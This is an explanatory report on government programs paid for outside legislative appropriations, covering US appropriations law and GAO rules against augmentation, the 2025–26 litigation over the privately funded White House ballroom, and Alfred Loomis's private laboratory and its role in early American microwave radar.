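# Secret and state-directed programs paid for outside the legislature's budget, from Dimona and Iran–Contra to artificial intelligence

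## How legislatures control spending, and what it means to escape that control

In a country with an elected legislature, the government can generally spend public money only after the legislature has approved it. This control is called the power of the purse. A president or minister who wants an army, a weapons laboratory or a spy service must ask the legislature for the money, and the legislature can refuse, reduce the amount or attach conditions.

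Governments have occasionally paid for programs with money from outside the legislature's budget. Israel raised private donations abroad for its nuclear reactor at Dimona. In the 1980s, officials in Ronald Reagan's White House used money from foreign governments and private donors to keep supplying the Contras, a rebel army in Nicaragua, after Congress had cut off funding. The Central Intelligence Agency has owned companies that covered part of their costs through commercial business. Artificial intelligence raises the issue in a new form, because private investors pay for most of the computing infrastructure behind the most capable models while governments want a growing say in what the companies build.

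### What an appropriation does

A legislature approves spending by passing an appropriation, a law that lets the government spend public money for a stated purpose and time, usually up to a stated amount. The law also creates a record that auditors can check afterwards.

Under the US Constitution's Appropriations Clause, "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ..." This means that nobody in the government may take money from the Treasury unless Congress has passed a law allowing it. The clause appears among the Constitution's prohibitions, apart from the list of Congress's powers to tax, borrow and raise armies, and it binds presidents and courts as well as Congress. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020), a guide from Congress's own research service, describes how strictly the Supreme Court has read the clause. In the mid-nineteenth century, a contractor's widow came to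 the Court with a jury's finding that the government owed her husband about $190,000. The Court turned her away, partly because Congress had appropriated nothing for the debt and not even the President could pay it without an appropriation.

The ceiling in an appropriation usually permits spending but does not require it. Congress's first annual appropriation, in 1789, gave the department of war "a sum not exceeding" $137,000. In 1803 Congress provided up to $50,000 for as many as fifteen gunboats, and Thomas Jefferson later reported that he had not spent the money because affairs on the Mississippi had calmed down. The purposes Congress sets can be narrow or very broad. The 1789 law divided spending for the whole government into four headings, and in 1934 Congress gave Franklin Roosevelt $950 million for whatever projects he chose.

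The second half of the Appropriations Clause requires "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money". Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates how agencies receive, pay out and use public money. Stiff notes that its opinions are influential, but that the executive branch has never considered itself bound by them.

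U.S. Supreme Court justices disagree about how much of this control the Constitution requires. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Court considered a financial regulator that does not return to Congress each year for money. The regulator draws what its director thinks reasonably necessary from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a cap that was about $734 million in fiscal year 2022. Seven justices upheld the arrangement, holding that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, dissented, writing that this reading turned the Appropriations Clause into "a minor vestige" because it required neither a time limit nor an upper limit on the sum. Under the majority's reading, Congress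 can generally choose whether to set ceilings and expiry dates, though the Constitution limits appropriations for armies to two years.

Congress can also steer an agency through a rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids or conditions a use of the money. A rider could, for example, bar the Navy from spending any money in the act on submarines. Presidents have sometimes refused to treat a rider as binding, arguing that it infringed powers the Constitution gives them. The Supreme Court has rarely sided with them. In 1872 it set aside a rider meant to strip presidential pardons of their effect, but Stiff finds no later case in which it disregarded a rider because of the separation of powers.

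Riders restrict only the use of appropriated money, a weakness that matters more for this report. If a friendly foreign government paid a shipyard to build the submarine, the Navy would have spent nothing from the Act, and a lawyer could argue that nobody had broken the rider, though other laws might still forbid the arrangement. The dispute over the Boland Amendments, the riders and related provisions with which Congress limited US support for the Contras between 1982 and 1986, was partly about a gap of this kind.

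### Kings with money of their own

The American rule comes from an English dispute over what would now be called off-budget money. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, medieval kings lived largely on hereditary revenue: rents from crown lands, and fines and fees from the royal courts. Parliament had not granted this income and had little claim to direct it. But wars cost more than the rents brought in, so kings had to ask Parliament for taxes, and Parliament began to specify what they could spend the taxes on. In the seventeenth century, rising prices made the king's own income too small even in peacetime.

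After the revolution of 1688–89, Parliament declared it illegal for the Crown to levy money without a parliamentary grant, and began granting some revenues for only a few years at a time. Ministers then had to come every year, as the historian G. M. Trevelyan put it, "cap in hand, to the House of Commons", and the Commons often bargained before granting the money.

In France, by contrast, the representative assembly, the Estates General, had given the kings permanent sources of revenue, and the Bourbons ruled from 1614 to 1789 without calling it. Even under the English settlement, Parliament voted some revenues for the monarch's whole reign, and historians whom Stiff cites believe that the eighteenth-century kings used this income to influence members of Parliament. The power of the purse depends on the ruler needing the legislature's money. A ruler with a dependable income from elsewhere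 can stop asking for it, and may even have money left over to influence legislators.

Modern parliamentary budgets do the same four jobs as an American appropriation. The government presents its estimates, the elected chamber votes sums under named headings, and auditors later compare the accounts with the vote. But a cabinet normally commands the majority that votes on its budget, so refusals are rarer than in Washington. They are also more drastic, because a government that cannot pass its budget usually falls.

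### Secret money, standing money and outside money

People often confuse three ways of paying for government that avoid an ordinary public vote each year. Only one of them removes the money from the legislature's control.

A classified appropriation, part of what journalists call the black budget, is secret spending that some or all legislators have voted for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used money that Congress had appropriated to the Army's Corps of Engineers and under the heading "Expediting Production", as Patterson (1945) explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders had the sums hidden in larger bills and told other members that the items were part of the war effort and could not be questioned.

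Consent given that blindly gives a legislature less control than ordinary consent, but it still gave Congress some. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in February 1945 because members of Congress were growing restless. His department had just told a House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project had used $1.2 billion (the total reached about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). It had declined to answer further questions, and the subcommittee did not press the matter. But a congressman named Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military appropriations, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson advised showing him a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads and housing, and wanted a decision by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday.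 Engel knew almost nothing about the bomb, but he could bargain because the War Department needed the House to vote.

Standing money is public spending that does not depend on an annual vote, and most of it is not secret. The first Congress paid customs collectors through fees, including $2.50 for each large ship that entered port, and Congress soon let the Post Office fund itself from postage. By fiscal year 2022, spending that needs no periodic appropriation made up nearly two-thirds of the federal budget, as Justice Elena Kagan noted in the U.S. Supreme Court case. All of it is authorized by laws that Congress can repeal. But standing money continues if nobody acts, so ending it takes a new law passed by both houses, whereas either house can end an annual program by declining to vote for it. The lenders' associations that sued the financial regulator objected to this difference, and the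 majority replied that the framers had seen the danger and set a time limit only on money for armies.

Outside money never enters the public accounts. It comes from a donor, a foreign government, or the earnings of a state-owned company. Officials do not need to ask for an appropriation because they draw nothing from the Treasury. In this report, "off-budget" refers to such money, which the legislature did not appropriate. US budget officials use the term more narrowly, for certain programs that the law keeps out of the main budget totals.

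Two cases from after the American Civil War show the limit of the constitutional rule. The government had seized property from Osborn and Knote, two supporters of the Confederacy, who later received presidential pardons and asked for the proceeds. The Supreme Court held that Osborn's pardon entitled him to his money, about $20,000, because it was still under the control of the court that had ordered the forfeiture. Knote got nothing because the government had already paid his money into the Treasury, and only an act of Congress could release it. Stiff adds that the Supreme Court appears never to have held that the Constitution requires an agency to deposit the money it receives.

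Some scholars would define "Treasury" more broadly. The law professor Kate Stith argued in the 1980s that it should cover all funds belonging to the United States, from whatever source and in whatever form. Her reading would close the gap that helped Osborn, but it might not cover a foreign king's check to a rebel army, since that money may never belong to the United States.

Congress has filled much of the gap with ordinary statutes. US law requires agencies to hand over to the Treasury most of the money they receive. It also forbids agencies to engage in augmentation, which means adding outside money or services, without legal authority, to what Congress gave them. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated. But a later Congress can amend these statutes or write exceptions into them, and the constitutional clause offers less protection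 than one might expect. According to Alito, the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing in the regulator's case that, on the government's reading, the clause would let an agency fund itself entirely with private money. Alito offered this as proof that the reading was absurd. The concession is not a ruling, and it concerned an agency that Congress had created and allowed to take the money, so it does not justify an official secretly raising money from a donor.

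When the money doesn't come from the legislature, either no one performs the four functions of an appropriation or someone else does. The legislature does not consent to the spending. The ceiling is whatever the payer can afford, the payer and the officials who asked for the money decide its purpose, and the records are in private ledgers or a foreign treasury. The legislature keeps its other powers, but it can use them only if it knows the program exists. It can then outlaw the activity, summon witnesses, or cut the budget of the office that arranged the payments, whose staff almost certainly draw public salaries.

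### Four questions to ask of any case

The cases differ a good deal in country, period and scale, but they can be compared by where the money came from, who controlled its use, which law applied and how the legislature found out.

The source of the money matters because funders expect different things in return. A donor may want only private thanks, a foreign government may want a favor, and an investor expects a profit and usually some say in the business.

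Control is harder to establish, and without it a case falls outside this subject. A program is state-directed when government sets its aims or makes its main decisions, whoever pays for it. A president does not direct a private factory by praising it. Better evidence of direction would be that officials chose who received the money, wrote the specifications, or could stop the payments.

An American company or another country's defense ministry may be legally free to do what a statute forbids an American agency to do. An agency can also lawfully spend money that the legislature never voted on. Some US agencies have gift authority, a statute that lets them accept and use donations, so Congress has approved accepting donations in general but not any particular sum.

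Ordinary budgets make it easy for a legislature to find out about a program, because auditors can trace public money. Where there is none, auditors have no obvious place to start, and the legislature may have to rely on reporters, courts, foreign intelligence services or luck. The Manhattan Project, which the Treasury paid for, was difficult to keep secret. It employed some 120,000 people, and Patterson admitted that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. Legislators would hear much less about a program with a smaller payroll and a private bank account.

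## US law against agencies spending money Congress did not give them

Congress wrote many of its rules on agency spending after agencies had found ways around its budgets. Stiff lists several of these practices. Agencies added money they had collected to their appropriations, and they used appropriations for purposes Congress had not approved. Some spent everything they had and then got more out of Congress. The statutes Congress passed in response cover public money from receipt to spending, and anyone who wanted to run a program on outside money would have to deal with them in roughly that order.

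### From the donor's check to the Treasury

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act (31 U.S.C. § 3302(b)) requires an official who receives "money for the Government" to deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable". The deposit does not increase the agency's budget, because an appropriation does not usually set aside "any particular pile of coin", in the words of an 1880 court decision that Stiff quotes. If a donor gives the Navy $1 million and no special law applies, the money joins the general pool, and the Navy can spend no more than before.

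Officials need an appropriation to take the million out again, and they cannot easily read one into vague language, because under § 1301(d) of the same title a law makes an appropriation only if it specifically says so. The Purpose Statute, § 1301(a), limits the money to the "objects for which the appropriations were made". Agencies have some discretion because an appropriation carries implied as well as express authority. Money for a laboratory presumably covers its electricity bill even if Congress never mentioned one, but it would not cover a second laboratory with a different mission.

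The Antideficiency Act's ban on overspending (§ 1341) covers commitments as well as payments, so an official can violate it before the agency pays anything. For example, if an official signs a $50 million contract relying on a donor's promise, and no statute lets the agency use the gift, the violation occurs at signing, even if the donor later pays in full. The Act also bans spending that violates a cap, condition or other limit on an appropriation, including limits set by riders.

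A companion provision, § 1342, bars officials from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. Without it, an agency could use unpaid helpers to expand its work, and they might later ask Congress to pay them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) derives the rule against augmentation mainly from these statutes. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service Office of the Inspector General* (2024) explains that the amount of an appropriation reflects Congress's judgment of how large a program should be, and that an agency overrides that judgment when it adds money from other sources.

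The 2024 decision concerned the office that audits and investigates the Postal Service. Its agents worked with the Justice Department on criminal cases in which the government often took the criminals' property, and the office wanted a share of the proceeds. It already received a fixed sum each year from the Postal Service's own fund. The office argued that the Justice Department had the power to reward its law-enforcement partners. The department replied that it could pay only agencies in a recognized forfeiture program, and the office belonged to none. GAO concluded that the office could not take the money.

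The Postal Service, including this office, is exempt from both the Miscellaneous Receipts Act and the Antideficiency Act. GAO instead based its answer on the fixed amount Congress had set for the office's funding. On this reading, when Congress sets a dollar amount, it also forbids the agency to supplement it with outside money, whether from a private donor or another part of the government.

### Money that an agency may keep

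Congress has made exceptions, and the most important for this subject is the authority to accept gifts. The National Park Service, for example, may accept gifts of money that serve the aims of the national parks (54 U.S.C. § 101101(2)). Two federal appeals judges, Millett and Garcia (2026), explain in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* that the donations go into a federal trust, and that Congress has appropriated its contents in advance, but only for the benefit of the Park Service, its activities or its services.

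Gift statutes differ greatly in how closely Congress supervises the gift. For donated White House furniture, Congress required that the pieces suit the original design of the house and that a committee, with members from bodies such as the American Institute of Architects, recommend which ones to accept. Congress set up no comparable committee for gifts of money to the Park Service.

Gift statutes like the Park Service's would probably pass the Supreme Court's 2024 test in *CFPB v. CFSA*, because they name both a source of money and the purposes for spending it. Congress has consented to the spending, but if the statute has no cap, private donors in effect set the amount of the appropriation. The dissenters' objection to laws without an upper limit applies to such a statute with some force, since the CFPB's funding at least had a cap.

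Congress can similarly let an organization pay its receipts into a revolving fund and spend from it without returning each year for permission. Such funds are relevant to the CIA companies covered in a later section. The Postal Service draws on one "without fiscal-year limitation", but Congress can still set a fixed limit on spending by one part of the organization, as it did with the inspector general's office.

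### One gift in three forms

A company that wants to help a federal agency train an AI model could offer $100 million in cash, computing time worth the same amount, or the use of a data center that the company would build with its own money and keep.

An agency without gift authority would have to send the cash to the Treasury. If it kept and spent the money, it would violate the Miscellaneous Receipts Act by failing to deposit it, and probably the Antideficiency Act by spending more than its appropriation. An agency with gift authority could keep the $100 million, but could use it only for the purposes in its gift statute. It would also need legal authority to train the model, because permission to accept money does not expand an agency's mission.

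The Miscellaneous Receipts Act refers to money, and donated computing time gives the agency no check to deposit. GAO could still object that the agency was running a larger program than Congress had paid for. The ban on voluntary services is a more direct obstacle, although it is arguable whether time on a machine counts as a service under it. Company engineers who tune the agency's model for free come closer to what the ban describes. A written promise never to ask for payment would remove one of the main reasons for the ban. A later section examines GAO's decisions on no-cost contracts and the AI services that companies have sold to agencies for a dollar or less. Authority to accept gifts might not solve the problem either, because a provision like the Park Service's mentions only donated money and so, as worded, would not cover computing time.

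If the company builds the data center with its own money and keeps it, the agency has received nothing, and neither the Miscellaneous Receipts Act nor the Purpose Statute applies to the company's spending. Officials can suggest the site, the size and even the design without spending beyond their appropriation.

The fiscal statutes apply again as soon as the agency commits its own resources. A promise to buy computing time from the data center needs an appropriation. The Constitution gives Congress control over federal land. Congress also appropriates officials' salaries for stated purposes, and a rider could forbid officials to spend their paid time on the project. The use of officials' paid time also mattered in the argument over the Contras, which a later section covers. To avoid all of these limits, an administration would have to leave the agency with no contract and no property in the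 project. It would then have to influence the company through persuasion or powers unrelated to spending.

### Whether the Constitution covers private money

The rules described so far are statutes, and legal scholars disagree about how far the Appropriations Clause imposes the same limits by itself. Kate Stith argued in 1988 that all spending from public funds requires an appropriation. J. Gregory Sidak answered in 1989 that the Constitution gives a president whom Congress has refused to fund "an implied power to incur claims against the Treasury", though only as far as is "minimally necessary" to carry out presidential duties (quoted in Stiff).

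Sidak's claim concerns public debt more than private gifts. A president with the power he describes could sign a contract or hire staff without an appropriation or a donor, and the United States would owe the bill. Stith's principle applies more directly to gifts, because money that an agency accepts becomes public money and then needs an appropriation. But neither argument, as Stiff reports it, settles what happens when a donor pays a third party and the government never owns the money.

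The administration did not rely on a theory like Sidak's in the recent litigation over the White House ballroom. It conceded that the executive branch has no inherent constitutional authority to construct the building, so the courts only had to decide what Congress had authorized. A president paying for an intelligence operation or a weapon would have more reason to claim an inherent power, because the Constitution gives the presidency a role in defense but not in the design of federal buildings.

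### The White House ballroom

On July 31, 2025, the White House announced that private donors would pay for a 90,000-square-foot ballroom where the East Wing stood. In October, workers demolished the East Wing in three days. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, sued in December. Judges Millett and Garcia found no earlier case of a president tearing down a substantial part of the White House while acting alone and with privately collected money. Congress had paid for the original East and West Wings, and in 1949 it provided $2 million for Harry Truman's renovation.

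The donors gave their money to the Park Service, which has legal authority to accept gifts. The staff who run the president's residence managed the building work. The Economy Act (31 U.S.C. § 1535) lets one part of the government order goods or services from another, but an agency cannot use it to obtain work it could not lawfully do itself. The government's lawyer agreed with this at the hearing and conceded that the project needed support from two laws, one for the Park Service and one for the president, because the money was given to the Park Service.

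On August 7, 2026, the appeals court ruled two to one that the construction was very likely unlawful, and upheld an order stopping most of the work above ground. The Park Service's founding statute requires it to conserve the scenery and historic objects in its parks. The judges could not see how demolishing a historic building would conserve it, and the Park Service itself had predicted "permanent adverse impacts" on the site in its assessment.

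The statute on the president's residence, 3 U.S.C. § 105(d), did not support the government's case either. Under it, sums "are authorized to be appropriated" for the residence's care, repair, alteration and improvement. In US budget law, that phrase means that a later Congress may provide money, and the president has no power under it until Congress does. For 2026, Congress had provided $2.475 million for maintenance and for health and safety problems. If the government's reading were right, Millett and Garcia wrote, a president could demolish and replace the whole White House "with any source of funding he can identify".

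Campaign Legal Center and CREW (2026), two watchdog groups that filed a brief in the case, argued that the gift statutes and the Economy Act prevent presidents from using private donations for pet projects. The laws do seem to set those limits, but gift authority also allowed the Park Service to take the donations. The limits came from the purposes Congress had attached to that authority, and a more loosely worded statute would have been less restrictive.

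The judges also relied heavily on a 1912 law that has little to do with finance. It forbids anyone to put up a building on federal public grounds in the District of Columbia without Congress's express authority (40 U.S.C. § 8106). The government replied that Congress had meant to stop unauthorized outsiders, but the text contains no such limit. The law makes the ballroom unusually hard to build with private money. It would not cover a data center on private land in Virginia, and no one would need to show that the data center conserved a historic object.

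The promise that taxpayers would pay nothing for the ballroom was not kept. The White House first estimated the cost at $200 million. By June 2026, contractors' invoices indicated a cost of at least $600 million, according to NPR's *Another court blocks White House ballroom work* (2026). The public radio station WYSO's *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to continue* (2026) put the taxpayers' share at $300 million or more. The project had grown to include bomb shelters, a hospital and other military facilities. In January the government had told the trial judge that the underground security work was independent of the ballroom. By April it was arguing that the two were inseparable, so an exception for security work should cover the entire building. The project had started with private money, and the government then added a large public cost without Congress having approved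 the whole project.

### Who can enforce the rules

Much day-to-day enforcement depends on officials policing themselves or one another, which can take a long time. The Postal Service's inspector general, a watchdog office, says it used forfeiture money for 17 years before another postal office cut off its access in fiscal year 2022, partly out of concern about augmentation. The inspector general asked GAO for a ruling that December. GAO replied two years later and did not demand repayment in its decision.

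Older practices can survive because nobody objects. In the ballroom case, the government argued that the Park Service had used the same general statute to build or renovate a regional headquarters, a tennis stadium and police stables in Washington. Millett and Garcia answered that the agency may have relied on that statute, but no one had challenged those projects in court.

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete and personal injury. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation*, decided on August 31, 2026, the Supreme Court's majority let construction of the ballroom continue because the Trust probably lacked standing. The Trust had relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who expected to visit the area around the White House about once a month. She said the ballroom's size would damage her enjoyment and study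 of the building. The majority called this distaste, and said that if distaste were enough, nearly anyone could challenge nearly anything the government did.

Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices dissented. Roberts wrote that earlier cases had recognized a wish to look at a particular crocodile as an interest that can support a lawsuit, and he saw no reason to treat a historian's wish to look at the White House differently. The majority answered that an interest in seeing something is necessary for standing but not sufficient. *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, agreed with Roberts that the majority had misapplied the precedents.

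The justices in the majority expressly declined to decide whether the ballroom was legal. Their order lasts only until the Supreme Court resolves the government's appeal, and the lower courts' reasoning on gifts and purposes has not been overturned. But the delay may decide the matter in practice, because construction can continue in the meantime. According to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump’s $400 million ballroom* (2026), crews were working 20 hours a day and expected to finish the framework in November and much of the facade by April.

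Private funding makes it even harder to establish standing to sue. Federal courts already turn away most people who sue merely as taxpayers, and a taxpayer's claim is weaker still when a donor pays. The lenders who challenged the financial regulator could sue because they had to obey its rules. A privately funded program that regulates nobody and damages nobody's property might have no obvious plaintiff, and a secret one would be even harder to challenge. The majority also gave weight to statements from the heads of the CIA, the FBI and other agencies that stopping the work would harm national security. The government could make that argument more easily for a secret weapons program than for a ballroom.

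Identifying the right defendant can also be hard. The government first said that the president's staff were running the ballroom project and that they were not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for suing federal agencies. It said that the Park Service, which is an agency, was "indisputably not directing" the work. In February 2026, the trial judge accepted the argument about the president's staff and refused to stop construction. When the Trust brought new claims, the government argued that the Park Service had independent authority to build the ballroom, which the judge wrote "came as a surprise".

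Congress could try to sue on its own behalf. The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Aide Says Loophole Could Sink Trump’s Ballroom* describes a proposal by Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security. He points to the House of Representatives' 2014 suit over payments to health insurers for which Congress had not appropriated money. A federal trial court ruled for the House in 2016.

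The House's 2014 suit is only partly a precedent for the ballroom. The House complained that public money was leaving the Treasury without an appropriation, which resembles any unapproved public spending on the ballroom. For the donated half, Congress has appropriated gifts to the Park Service for Park Service purposes, so its lawyers would have to argue that officials had used the money for something else. The Speaker and the House as a body also backed the 2014 suit. The Daily Beast reports that Democrats, who have vowed to block the construction, are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, about two months after the framework should be up.

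## Alfred Loomis's private laboratory and early American radar

Radar finds ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed almost half of the radar deployed in the Second World War, according to MIT News. Some of its first staff came from the private laboratory of Alfred Loomis, a Wall Street banker. The gift statutes applied to the White House ballroom because its donors gave their money to a federal agency. Loomis spent his own money on his own property, so the laws on agency spending did not affect him. Federal money began to replace his in the autumn of 1940.

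### A banker's physics laboratory

Loomis trained as a lawyer, but during the First World War the Army put him in charge of research on shells in flight at its Aberdeen proving ground. There he invented an instrument to measure their speed and got to know the physicist Robert W. Wood. After the war he and his brother-in-law ran Bonbright, an investment bank specializing in public utilities. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Loomis Laboratory*, a favorable account from an association of donors, describes how he turned the firm's assets into cash before the crash of 1929. He then bought stocks whose prices had collapsed and made another $50 million in the first years of the Depression.

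*Alfred Lee Loomis*, the physicist Luis Alvarez's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, traces the laboratory to the 1920s, when Loomis offered to pay for research that Wood wanted to do but his university department could not afford. They began in Loomis's garage at Tuxedo Park, New York, where they killed fish and mice with ultrasound and tried to work out how it did the damage. When they ran out of room, Loomis bought a stone mansion nearby and fitted it with research rooms, a machine shop and bedrooms for visitors. Einstein, Bohr and Heisenberg were among the guests, and a private train brought people to his conferences.

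Loomis chose the research topics himself and changed them often. In 1928 he ordered three astronomical clocks from a London workshop, at about $1,200 each, when only five observatories in the world owned one. He used them to show that the moon affects pendulum clocks. In the 1930s he recorded the brain waves of sleeping people. The laboratory's collected papers for 1927 to 1937 number sixty-six.

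### Microwaves before the government wanted them

In 1939 Loomis turned the laboratory from pure science to war technology and began building a radar to detect aircraft with microwaves, radio waves only a few centimeters long. A small antenna can focus such short waves into a narrow beam, so a microwave set can fit inside an aircraft and still locate a target precisely. But nobody had a powerful source of microwaves. The best in America was the klystron, a vacuum tube that produced about one watt at a wavelength of ten centimeters. The Sperry Gyroscope Company had bought an interest in the patents and built a small factory in California. Loomis became its first customer and, according to Alvarez, arrived "checkbook in hand".

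His set sent out a continuous wave and relied on the Doppler effect. The echo from an approaching plane returns at a slightly higher frequency than the outgoing wave, and the difference reveals the plane's motion. Police later used the same principle to catch speeding drivers. A simple set of this kind detects movement but does not measure distance. Pulsed radar measures distance by sending short bursts and timing their echoes. A burst takes about 100 millionths of a second to reach a plane 15 kilometers away and return.

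The federal government already had radar programs. The Naval Research Laboratory had detected an aircraft with pulses in December 1934, using waves much longer than microwaves, and by 1940 the Navy was installing sets on its largest ships. The Army's Signal Corps had tried microwaves first, but by 1936 its work had stalled because its transmitters were too weak, and it adopted the Navy's method. Loomis took up microwaves after the Army had dropped them, when weak transmitters were still the main obstacle. An Army laboratory would have had to justify a second attempt to its superiors, but Loomis could pay for one himself. By the summer of 1940, his was one of two microwave radar sets in the United States.

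Nuclear research followed a similar course. Private foundations were the main funders of university work on separating uranium isotopes and on the chain reaction in 1939 and 1940, according to Atomic Archive. Loomis told Alvarez early in 1940 that his next big project was to find money for Enrico Fermi's plans for a chain reaction, but he turned to radar instead. Congressional leaders arranged the disguised appropriations that eventually paid for the bomb.

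### From Tuxedo Park to MIT

In June 1940, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush took Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a federal body to coordinate civilian research on weapons. Bush was the president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organization. Roosevelt approved the proposal at a fifteen-minute meeting, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was created that month. MIT's president, Karl Compton, headed its detection division and set up a Microwave Committee under Loomis. Its other members came from Bell Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry, along with Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron. The committee spent the summer surveying American radar and concluded that microwaves were promising but still lacked a strong source.

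The British had a much more powerful microwave transmitter, the cavity magnetron, which two physicists at the University of Birmingham had invented in February. A mission under the scientist Henry Tizard reached Washington around the beginning of September with permission to share it and other British military secrets. On September 19 a member of the mission showed the magnetron to the Microwave Committee. Tests at Bell Laboratories measured about 15 kilowatts at ten centimeters, thousands of times the klystron's output. The British wanted American help because, in Alvarez's account, everyone in Britain with the right skills was already working on more immediate problems of the war.

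Loomis invited the mission and his committee to Tuxedo Park for the last weekend of September. They agreed that the most urgent task was a radar for night fighters, to help stop the German bombing of Britain. The other two projects in the first program were a long-range navigation system and a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, founded later to work on air defense, the joint planning took three weeks in all.

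The committee wanted a single central laboratory, but the NDRC had no authority to operate one and could only contract with an existing institution. Frank Jewett of Bell Laboratories offered his company's facilities. According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, Loomis, Bush and the committee's secretary, Edward Bowles, pressed for a university instead. Compton worried about the effect on his campus but agreed on October 17 to host the laboratory. He stayed out of the formal decision, and on October 25 the NDRC approved a contract with initial funding of $455,000. Loomis chose the name "Radiation Laboratory", which suggested nuclear physics and hid the work on radar.

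The new laboratory's staff held their first group meeting on November 11. Loomis closed the Tuxedo Park laboratory that month so that his people could join them. He demonstrated its klystron radar to the new laboratory's founding physicists, who had never seen a working radar. The set was scrapped immediately afterward.

### How public money replaced private money

Since the contract came before the first meeting, the laboratory did not need a private donor to open. But its federal support was insecure. According to Wikipedia's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, the NDRC depended on the president's emergency fund, which left it chronically short of money and on uncertain legal footing. Congress had not voted money specifically for microwave radar, but it had given the president public money to spend at his discretion, much as it had in 1934.

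A wealthy backer could have promised to cover salaries if the emergency money ran out. Alvarez, who joined the staff in November 1940, mentions no such guarantee, though his memoir says little about the laboratory's accounts. One form of private help is easier to document. Research Corporation's *Research Corp MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) describes how the private foundation set up a company in 1941 to build prototypes of the laboratory's designs. The company's customers were the armed forces. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the wartime research program, reports that the company made fifty radars for the Signal Corps in 1942 and that American troops took five of them into the invasion of North Africa.

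In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Congress funded directly. By then the laboratory already had results. On January 4 a radar set on the roof of an MIT building had picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the river. On February 7, during what Baxter calls "a gloomy session," the Microwave Committee learned by telephone that the set had tracked a small plane out to two and a half miles. In March an airborne version detected other aircraft up to five miles away, and later that month it detected a surfaced submarine at three miles.

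The laboratory's contracts eventually totaled $106.8 million, more than 230 times the first one. Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII* gives a budget of nearly $4 million a month for a staff of almost 4,000. The $50 million Loomis made in the early Depression would have covered about a year at that rate.

### What Loomis's money achieved

Loomis's spending contributed little to the radar technology that was eventually adopted. His klystron set was obsolete within weeks of the magnetron's arrival, and most of the Radiation Laboratory's early scientists were young nuclear physicists whom Lawrence recruited from universities. HackerNoon's *How the Rad Lab at MIT was more important than Los Alamos*, a blog post that draws on Jennet Conant's book *Tuxedo Park*, calls the Radiation Laboratory a continuation of the one Loomis owned. The two laboratories shared a purpose and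 some staff, but their equipment had little in common.

The money did prepare Loomis to act quickly. By September 1940 he had spent more than a year on microwave detection and could see at once what the magnetron made possible. Alvarez cites the Tuxedo Park radar as one reason the British briefed Loomis at all. His wealth also made the committee's work easier. Lawrence said after the war that Loomis had used it effectively in "entertaining the right people", and that without him radar would have come much later, with an enormous loss of American lives.

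Lawrence, however, was a close friend of Loomis and owed him a good deal. Loomis had rallied leading scientists behind the Rockefeller Foundation's $2.5 million grant for Lawrence's new cyclotron, then helped him bargain for the copper and iron. Alvarez was hardly more neutral, since Loomis counted him among his "other sons". Much of the work would probably have gone ahead without Loomis. The Tizard Mission would still have brought the magnetron to Washington, Bush's committee would still have existed, and Bell Laboratories was eager to do the work. Loomis probably saved months rather than years, though that mattered a great deal in 1940 and 1941.

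This case is mild compared with others in this report. Congress had not forbidden microwave research or refused to fund it, so Loomis was not helping anyone avoid a vote. Government direction and his private funding also overlapped only briefly. He funded and directed the laboratory until the summer of 1940, and after November the government paid for the work through contracts and a federal committee directed it. In between, he chaired a government committee while paying to run his own laboratory and house a foreign delegation. Alvarez does not mention anyone raising the ban on voluntary services. Loomis continued to spend smaller sums of his own on government work, and kept a hotel room in Washington throughout the war, partly so he could meet the Secretary of War at short notice.

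### A patron on the committee

Critics could object that a rich man used his money to reach a position from which he set public priorities, and a fair amount of evidence supports them. SNAC's archival biography, *Loomis, Alfred L. (Alfred Lee), 1887-1975*, records that Loomis had sat on MIT's governing board since 1931. His committee helped to place the laboratory at MIT, and the companies with seats on the committee received the first orders for components. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was Loomis's cousin. The navigation system in the first program was Loomis's own idea. Nobody had elected him, and secrecy kept outsiders from questioning his choices.

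Some of these choices had other support. Bush also judged MIT the best site, although he was not disinterested, having been the institute's vice president. Night-fighter radar came first because the British needed it. The navigation system, Loran, used pairs of shore stations that sent out synchronized pulses. The difference between the arrival times of a pair's pulses placed a ship on a curve, and a second pair of stations gave another curve that crossed the first at the ship's position. Loran had a range of about 700 miles by day and 1,400 at night, and it eventually covered more than half the globe. Its success shows that Loomis had good judgment, but another patron with the same access might have had worse.

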